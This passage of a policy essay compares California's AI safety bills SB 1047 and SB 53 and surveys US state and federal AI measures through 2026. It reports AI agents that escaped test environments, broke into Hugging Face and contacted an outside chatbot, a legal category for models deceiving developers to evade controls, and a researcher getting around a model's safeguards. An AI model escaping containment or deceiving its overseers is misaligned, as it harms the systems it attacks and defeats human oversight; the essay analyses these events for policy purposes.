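- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

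Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The two laws compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
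| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company chooses the measures, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the company publishes a report |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to do it promptly | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that have harmed nobody | Within 15 days or 24 hours, mostly after serious harm |
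| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency updates it every year | A state department makes recommendations, and the Legislature decides |

SB 53 is better in a few respects. It explicitly counts the computation a developer uses for later training, including reinforcement learning, which matters more now that reasoning models depend on it. Regular reports on internal use inform officials about models that the public may never see. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The Office of Emergency Services can also let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard, which reduces the patchwork that OpenAI had complained about.

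In most other respects SB 53 is weaker. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely* (2025) includes it among the state's watered-down technology laws, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened it. The year of waiting explains the law's attention to later training, since reasoning models had spread in the meantime. But California dropped the audit and shutdown requirements mainly because a weaker bill could become law. Nothing learned in that year showed that audits were useless or that developers didn't need to be able to shut a model down.

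The weaker bill, SB 53, at least became law, and some former opponents accepted it. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* quotes Ball calling it a "victory for reasonable voices". Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes structured transparency as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. That is a fair defence of the disclosure rules but an odd reason to leave out audits, which would have tested whether the disclosures were true. SB 53 also gives no state agency the right to run its own tests on a model.

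### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment proposal to regulate developers, might have addressed Newsom's complaint about compute thresholds better than SB 53 did. Its sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

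The main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in the month of the veto. It outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took too little computation to fall under SB 1047. A spending test would have covered OpenAI regardless of how it built o1-mini.

Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and his co-author Ketan Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation it used to generate artificial training data or to run a failed experiment. If states answer differently, a company might have to report a model in one state but not in another. Regulating the developer avoids some of these disputes. The company could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide whether a modified system was a "new" model.

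Some risks don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a secret training method. Dozens of small models working together might do something that none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Nothing a drug manufacturer does normally makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

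Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and there would be few companies to watch. If dangerous models from small developers became common, they think a spending test would still be necessary but not sufficient, and they admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk.

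SB 53 is a compromise between regulating models and regulating developers. It covers companies based on the computation used to train their models, but many of its duties concern the companies' conduct, including their internal governance and security. Because the law also tests a company's revenue rather than its spending, a company could spend billions developing a powerful model before selling anything, and most of the law would not apply to it until its revenue passed $500 million.

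### The first year of SB 53

The attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the reporting rules, and they did not apply to it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been killed or injured. The closest reporting category was deception of the developer, but the state would have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

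SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. An incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that it had to report the attack. Wiener says that Newsom should have accepted the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

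In this case an earlier report might have added little, because Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, days after it happened. Reporting matters more for less visible incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. If that is true, the public did not know about at least 53. Many may have been minor, but SB 53 gave officials no right to see a list and judge for themselves.

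OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the request came after the company's own models had escaped from testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack quite precisely, but would be less useful if the next serious incident took a different form.

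Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Those are general laws, similar to those states had used against Meta, and neither report mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

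The penalties are small, and a court order requiring safer testing would matter more. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it can prove. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. The shutdown duty in SB 1047, which California dropped, would have required OpenAI to be able to stop training promptly and to describe beforehand when it would do so. That would not have guaranteed a faster response, but an auditor could have asked who had the authority to stop a run at short notice.

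It is too early to say how much evidence SB 53 has produced. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies filed reports in 2026. By November, no penalty under the law was publicly known.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the same limit as in SB 1047, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

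Illinois adopted another part of the vetoed bill. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require independent safety audits of AI developers, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener expects audits might also return in California under its next governor.

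The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The spread of transparency laws offers some support for that view, because New York and Illinois could build on California's model and add duties that California had dropped. But states were restoring those duties one at a time, two years after California's legislature had passed them together in SB 1047.

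In September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act.

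## The reversal of early US federal measures, and the return of federal action in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Over the following year, his administration abandoned most of Biden's plans for frontier AI and tried to stop states from making their own rules. In June 2026, it sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Biden's order had not given officials the power to take such action.

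### What ended and what survived

The revocation ended companies' continuing duty to report their training runs, security and test results. Three days later Trump ordered officials to identify other actions taken under Biden's order that might hold back American AI, and to suspend or rescind them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had published in their last days in office. The rule would have required export licences for the weights of the most capable unpublished models.

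Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and help American companies resist burdensome rules abroad.

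Much of the testing continued. CAISI published an assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Anthropic said it spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of its Fable 5 model with the US government, the British institute and others before releasing it in June 2026 (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Companies also kept publishing their own test results, at first by choice and from 2026 partly because California required it.

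The revocation ended the legal duty, but much of the activity continued. However, officials lost early notice of planned training runs and large computing clusters. The testing agreements did not replace that notice because they covered models that companies had already built or nearly finished.

### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because talks on a five-year version had just collapsed and few senators wanted to be seen defending a measure that was going to fail. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

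Trump then tried to do without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. A president can give orders to federal agencies but cannot cancel a state's law, so this order relied on indirect pressure, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describe:

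- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Federal regulators would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The administration would draft a law to preempt state rules. It published an outline on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

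Federal pressure had some effect before the government had won any case. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled on it. The new law relies on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

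In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a state AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, with safety plans, incident reports and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Utah's Republican voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he beat a sitting senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

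Other states resisted. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto, and the California and New York laws stayed in place. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal regulation already preempts laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority. By late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

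### A voluntary order, signed at the second attempt

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find long-overlooked flaws in important software, and at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. This pushed the administration towards a policy on frontier models.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical.

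Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. A capability test should not go out of date the way a compute threshold does. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has set the limit sensibly.

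The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the delay followed objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sean Cooksey of BGR thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the order hardly changed. He said companies still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory.

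### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June, with safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a much smaller group of users.

Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main demand, that the company obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. Failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties. The demand covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it complied by disabling both models for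 everyone, a "freeze" broader than the order required.

Lutnick cited two legal powers:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials require a licence when technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

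Both powers exist, but the law firm Mayer Brown questions this use of them in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the software is not transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department could not already do so. The second power also concerns particular countries, yet the letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

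The factual basis for the directive was also disputed, and Lutnick's letter gave no reason. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the directive to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive reported to officials. Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

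On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the administration lifted the remaining limits on 30 June. The directive had lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether it was lawful.

It may have influenced other companies anyway. On the day Lutnick eased the limits, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can gradually become a rule without the usual public notice and comment.

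### Requests after the summer's break-ins

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the government relied mostly on voluntary measures. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government had finished its testing framework by 3 August, about when the June order required it. But the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

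In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same day he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, which explains the name of the body he announced on 4 October.

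Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how agencies learn about break-ins and other failures, and how they could use their existing powers to respond, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

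The Force has two jobs, keeping America ahead and protecting Americans, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate reactors. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, also runs the FTC, which is investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents.

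| Federal measure in 2026 | Date | What companies legally have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, on early access to models | 2 June | Nothing, because sharing a model is voluntary |
| Export-control letter | 12 June | Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access, until 30 June |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Statement on disclosing incidents | 9 October | Unclear |
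| Practices for responding to incidents | 16 October | Nothing, because the practices are voluntary |
| FTC subpoenas | October | OpenAI and Anthropic must produce documents |

Accounts of the 9 October statement differ on whether it is binding. ASPI's *Ukraine’s drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026), a news digest from an Australian research institute, says the administration now "requires" companies to disclose incidents immediately. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Force "called on" them to do so. Neither names a law behind the demand, so it looks more like a request than a legal requirement, though companies would be unwise to refuse it.

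ASPI also relays a report that in September the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then restored access in October. If this is right, testing under voluntary agreements depends on the goodwill of governments as well as companies.

### Congress and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal AI law in June that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption. Fiefia, a state lawmaker who signed the letter, still objected in December, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal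 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For comparison, ChatGPT had been public for barely three years when Trump signed his order against state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applied to developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. State rules could then still differ, but Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one consistent standard because differing rules are especially expensive for small companies.

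Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead with the bill without Obernolte. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. At the start of December the bill was still a proposal, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

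### Why the first measures were easy to undo

The 2023 order came before any visible catastrophe, and its reports were confidential, so hardly anyone outside the government noticed when they stopped. That helps explain why few people defended the order. Its early timing doesn't explain the revocation by itself, because Britain and the EU acted just as early. The British institute still outlasted a change of government, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models began on schedule.

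Trump could revoke the order without a vote in Congress because it was an executive order. He needed Congress or the courts to remove state laws, and in 2025 he failed to get the moratorium through the Senate. Legal form only partly explains which measures lasted, however, since CAISI survived without a statute and pressure from the Justice Department and xAI was enough to undo Colorado's.

Trump wanted Biden's order gone because of party politics. Republicans had already promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, calling it dangerous and full of left-wing ideas. The order also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights, so the reporting duty disappeared along with provisions that Republicans disliked for other reasons. The parties were less divided on state laws, as the Senate vote and Fiefia's victory show.

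The administration's explanation is competition, above all with China. "The risk of not being first is high", Clayton said when he took charge of the Force. This concern may be sincere, but the administration has not applied it consistently. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Its supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, a few weeks of paperwork a year for each company surely threatened America's lead less than selling these chips to China.

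Lobbying probably mattered more in the campaign against state laws than in the revocation, because AI companies had largely accepted the idea of reporting. A large political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the order. Schruers's group claimed that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's own economist assumed. Industry lobbying has had mixed results, with losses in the Senate and in Connecticut. Some companies now want binding rules. In October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems.

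Party politics and the order's legal form together best explain its revocation. Issuing the order early made both problems worse, because it had no visible benefits yet and therefore few supporters.

### Leicht's case that advocates moved too soon

In December 2024, after Trump's election but before the revocation, Anton Leicht made an early version of the timing argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). He argued that the policy window had opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities existed, and that safety advocates rushed to use it, trying to regulate systems nobody had yet built. Leicht accepted that there was strong evidence for the risks, but he doubted that governments should have acted on them so soon.

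He described several drawbacks of seeking restrictions early. Advocates had to describe disasters vividly to win support, and their qualifications got lost in short meetings and press reports. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were a much more urgent danger than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility, which could make officials slower to believe a better-founded warning.

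Early rules also burden companies immediately, while their benefits come later or remain invisible. A company has to fill in forms this year to prevent a harm that may never happen. This makes such rules easy to oppose, and Leicht thought opponents would fight the next one more effectively because they now knew each other and had practised their arguments. Critics of SB 1047 had mostly kept opposing it even after its sponsor made concessions.

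Advocates also gained allies who made them look partisan. In Europe, they defended the whole AI Act to save its rules on general-purpose models. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs from AI.

Leicht thought advocates should have focused on building, funding and legally protecting the AI safety institutes, which gained expertise while making few enemies. Governments could then have relied on the institutes when dangers became more concrete. He conceded that his argument is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly, with no smaller disasters as warnings. He also wrote that if 2023 was the only chance to pass strong rules, advocates should have pushed harder.

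Casper and colleagues' case for compulsory reports exposes a gap in Leicht's argument, although they were not replying to him. An institute without legal powers sees only what companies agree to show it. Leicht could reply that even a light reporting duty has political drawbacks, and Biden's order is a fair example.

Events since then support him in several ways. Smaller incidents did come first, public concern rose, and CAISI outlasted the order that had made it controversial. But the early campaigns achieved more than he expected. When the second window opened in 2026, California already had a disclosure law in force, and New York and Illinois were building on it. The FRONTIER Act uses the compute threshold suggested in the 2023 white paper and, like the paper, covers transparency, audits and reporting. Legislators seem to have acted faster in 2026 because others had spent three years arguing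 over the drafts.

### Ball's forecast, two years later

Dean Ball predicted in 2024 that evidence of real danger would push the federal government to act, and that legislators could then write a law to fit it. He was right that the government would respond. Trump signed the June order about two months after the announcement of Mythos, and Lutnick sent his letter within days of Fable 5's public release. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the accord followed 75 days later. These responses all came well within the 6 to 18 months that Ball thought policymakers would have.

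He was less right about the law. By 1 December, 138 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Congress had passed no law in response. The strongest measure of the year, a licence requirement for foreign customers, applied to one company for less than three weeks, and its legal basis was doubtful. It would have done nothing to contain the agents that later broke into Hugging Face.

Ball could fairly answer that 2026 was a mild test, because no AI system had caused mass casualties and a catastrophe might well lead to a law within weeks. But relying on that response would mean waiting for a catastrophe, and supporters of SB 1047 wanted to act before one happened.

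Officials also used strong powers that year for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Mounk and Ball discussed one case in a podcast interview. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, sought to renegotiate. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies under foreign control. Ball, who had drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, strongly criticised the decision. Michael is now another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

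### Easy to correct, easy to abolish

Biden's reporting duty and Lutnick's directive were both easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended. This was useful in June 2026, whether or not the directive was justified, because the government could ease it after two weeks and drop it four days later without waiting for Congress. But the same flexibility let a new president abolish the reporting duty in January 2025, although it provided information and imposed little burden, before anyone had shown that it was useless.

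But a reversal corrects a mistake only if someone has first identified the mistake. The National Institutes of Health came closer to doing this after 1978, when it had to discuss each proposed change to its recombinant DNA guidelines in public. This took longer than signing an order, but the agency still revised the guidelines several times in four years. Neither an executive order nor a letter to one company requires such discussion.

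One way to reduce the difficulty is to make it easier to change a rule's details than to repeal the rule. Winter and Bullock's plan does this by establishing CAISI in law while leaving agencies to define a frontier model. Congress could likewise put a reporting duty in a statute, with a fixed date for review, so that ending it would take at least a debate and a vote. Trump can veto such a statute, however. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and the Democrats' new majorities are up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate.

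## What the cases share, and a model of acting now against waiting

The table puts the same four questions to the four older technologies and the five attempts to govern frontier AI.

| Case | What people knew | What they could still change | Who could change it | How easily they could correct the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A plausible hazard, but no known illness | Most experiments were still to come | NIH, through its grants | Easily, once NIH had a procedure for amendments |
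| Nuclear power | How a reactor could fail, but not how often | The choice of design, until utilities ordered dozens of plants | The Atomic Energy Commission and the utilities | With great difficulty, over decades |
| Early internet | Disputes over defamation and indecency | Most of the law on online business | Congress, the courts and the White House | With difficulty, because large firms came to rely on the liability shield |
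| Social media | Predators and bullying, but little about depression | Age limits and access to data | Congress and the companies | Congress passed no new rule, and lawsuits came late |
| The 2023 licensing proposal | How harm might arise, but not how likely it was | The next generation of models | A few companies, since no agency had clear powers | Easily for reports, less easily for licences |
| Biden's reporting duty | Little about companies' private test results | What officials would learn before a release | The president | Very easily, and the next president revoked it |
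| EU AI Act | Risky uses in 2021, powerful models later | Products not yet on sale | The Commission, Parliament and national governments | Fairly easily, since a new law moved the dates in about eight months |
| California's two bills | Expected dangers, but no major incident | Testing and shutdown plans | The legislature and the governor | Yearly under the vetoed bill, by a new law under SB 53 |
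| Federal action in 2025 and 2026 | By July 2026, that AI agents had broken into real systems | Access to new models | The president at once, Congress slowly | Easily, since the export directive lasted 18 days |

People in these cases usually had some idea of how harm could happen, but no good estimate of how likely or how large it would be. The cases differ more in who had the power to act, and most in how easily people could correct the rule. Ease of correction depended at least as much on the rule's legal form as on the technology.

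A rule that is easy to change may still change for poor reasons. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how four AI frameworks, including Biden's order and the EU AI Act, provide for revision. None specifies what information should lead to a change. For example, the EU AI Act doesn't make clear what the EU would have to learn before it took a use of AI off the high-risk list. The paper doesn't consider this necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate everything tend to fail. But it means lobbying or missed deadlines can change a rule as easily as evidence can.

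### Parson's easy and hard risks

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson asks why industrial countries have managed some technological risks much better than others. He finds three kinds that they have managed fairly well:

- Risks with familiar mechanisms. A factory process may be new, but if it gives off a known pollutant, regulators already know roughly what the pollutant does and how to limit it.
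- Risks in systems with precaution built into equipment and routine, such as nuclear plants and airliners.
- Risks that come from scientific research itself, such as recombinant DNA.

He also finds three kinds that have caused much more trouble:

- Risks with newly discovered mechanisms. In the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists needed time to check the claim, and the industry had a reason to dispute it.
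- Risks driven by how people respond. When cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving.
- Risks from diffuse capabilities that share one name. Parson's examples include nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. Rules for such a broad category can burden harmless work and miss dangerous work.

This classification corrects Collingridge's assumption that people who know little about a young technology will also know little about its effects. As Parson observes, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". A regulator should therefore ask how new the mechanism of harm is, which may have little to do with how new the technology is.

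Parson offers these groups as a loose classification. They overlap, and some of the successes may have been luck. One of his research cases is the fear that new particle accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts disagreed about whether the idea even deserved an assessment. The physicists went ahead and nothing happened, but that is weak evidence that the assessment was sound, because nobody would have been alive to observe the other outcome.

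### Where frontier AI belongs

Parson placed AI among the diffuse capabilities in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. That is clearly right for AI as a whole, which includes both spam filters and models that can break into computers. The term "frontier model" was partly an attempt to solve the problem of diffuseness by marking off a small part of AI with a measurable boundary. This has only partly worked, since an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 can stay below a compute threshold.

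The mechanisms of harm vary even within frontier AI. If a model helped someone spread a disease, doctors would at least understand the infection. If a model deceived its developer and pursued its own goals, the mechanism would be new, and experts still disagree about how it could lead to a catastrophe. The harm from tailored disinformation depends mostly on how people respond to it.

The conditions for control depend on the stage of development. Before release, they look fairly good, because a few expert companies train the models in large data centres, much as a few utilities run reactors. The attack on Hugging Face also began inside a company's own test, so the risk came from research. But AI companies pay for their own research and compete with one another, so they lack the public funding and the close community that made Parson's research cases easy to control. AI also has far less agreement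 about strict precaution than aviation does.

After a company publishes a model's weights, controlling the model becomes about as hard as controlling gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when Parson wrote. He saw only two options for such technologies: intervening earlier, during research and development, or letting them spread and assuming that all will be well.

Frontier AI therefore belongs with the hard cases, mainly because its risks are poorly understood and many of those risks depend on how others use the models. It is unusual among them because control over a model can collapse on the day its weights become public, so tests and safeguards are worth much more before that day than after it.

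For hard cases, Parson thinks regulators should be willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, provided they can later tighten, loosen or redirect them. He would give expert bodies more discretion, including over what counts as the regulated technology. He admits this would shift some power away from elected legislators and make regulators harder to hold to account.

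### Option value

Economists can put a value on keeping a decision reversible. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can leave out this value.

Suppose a valley is worth 16 if developed and, if left wild, is equally likely to turn out to be worth 30 or nothing. The wild valley has an expected value of 15, so comparing expected values favours building. But if the owner waits until the wild valley's worth is known, half the time they keep something worth 30, and half the time they build and get 16, for an average of 23. The option value is the difference between 23 and 15, or 8, ignoring any cost of delay. The argument doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. According to the OECD, it requires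 uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more.

Option value can also favour acting early. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) considers cases in which failing to act is the irreversible step. Suppose sewage feeds algae in a lake and the trout decline. Authorities who treat the sewage can stop if they later learn that the lake was never in danger. But if they wait too long, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may not come back even after the water is clean.

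Both kinds of irreversibility can occur in the same problem, where they "work in opposite directions" (Pindyck 1998, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*). There is reason to wait because a power company can't recover the money it spends on pollution controls, but also reason to act because some kinds of damage can't be undone.

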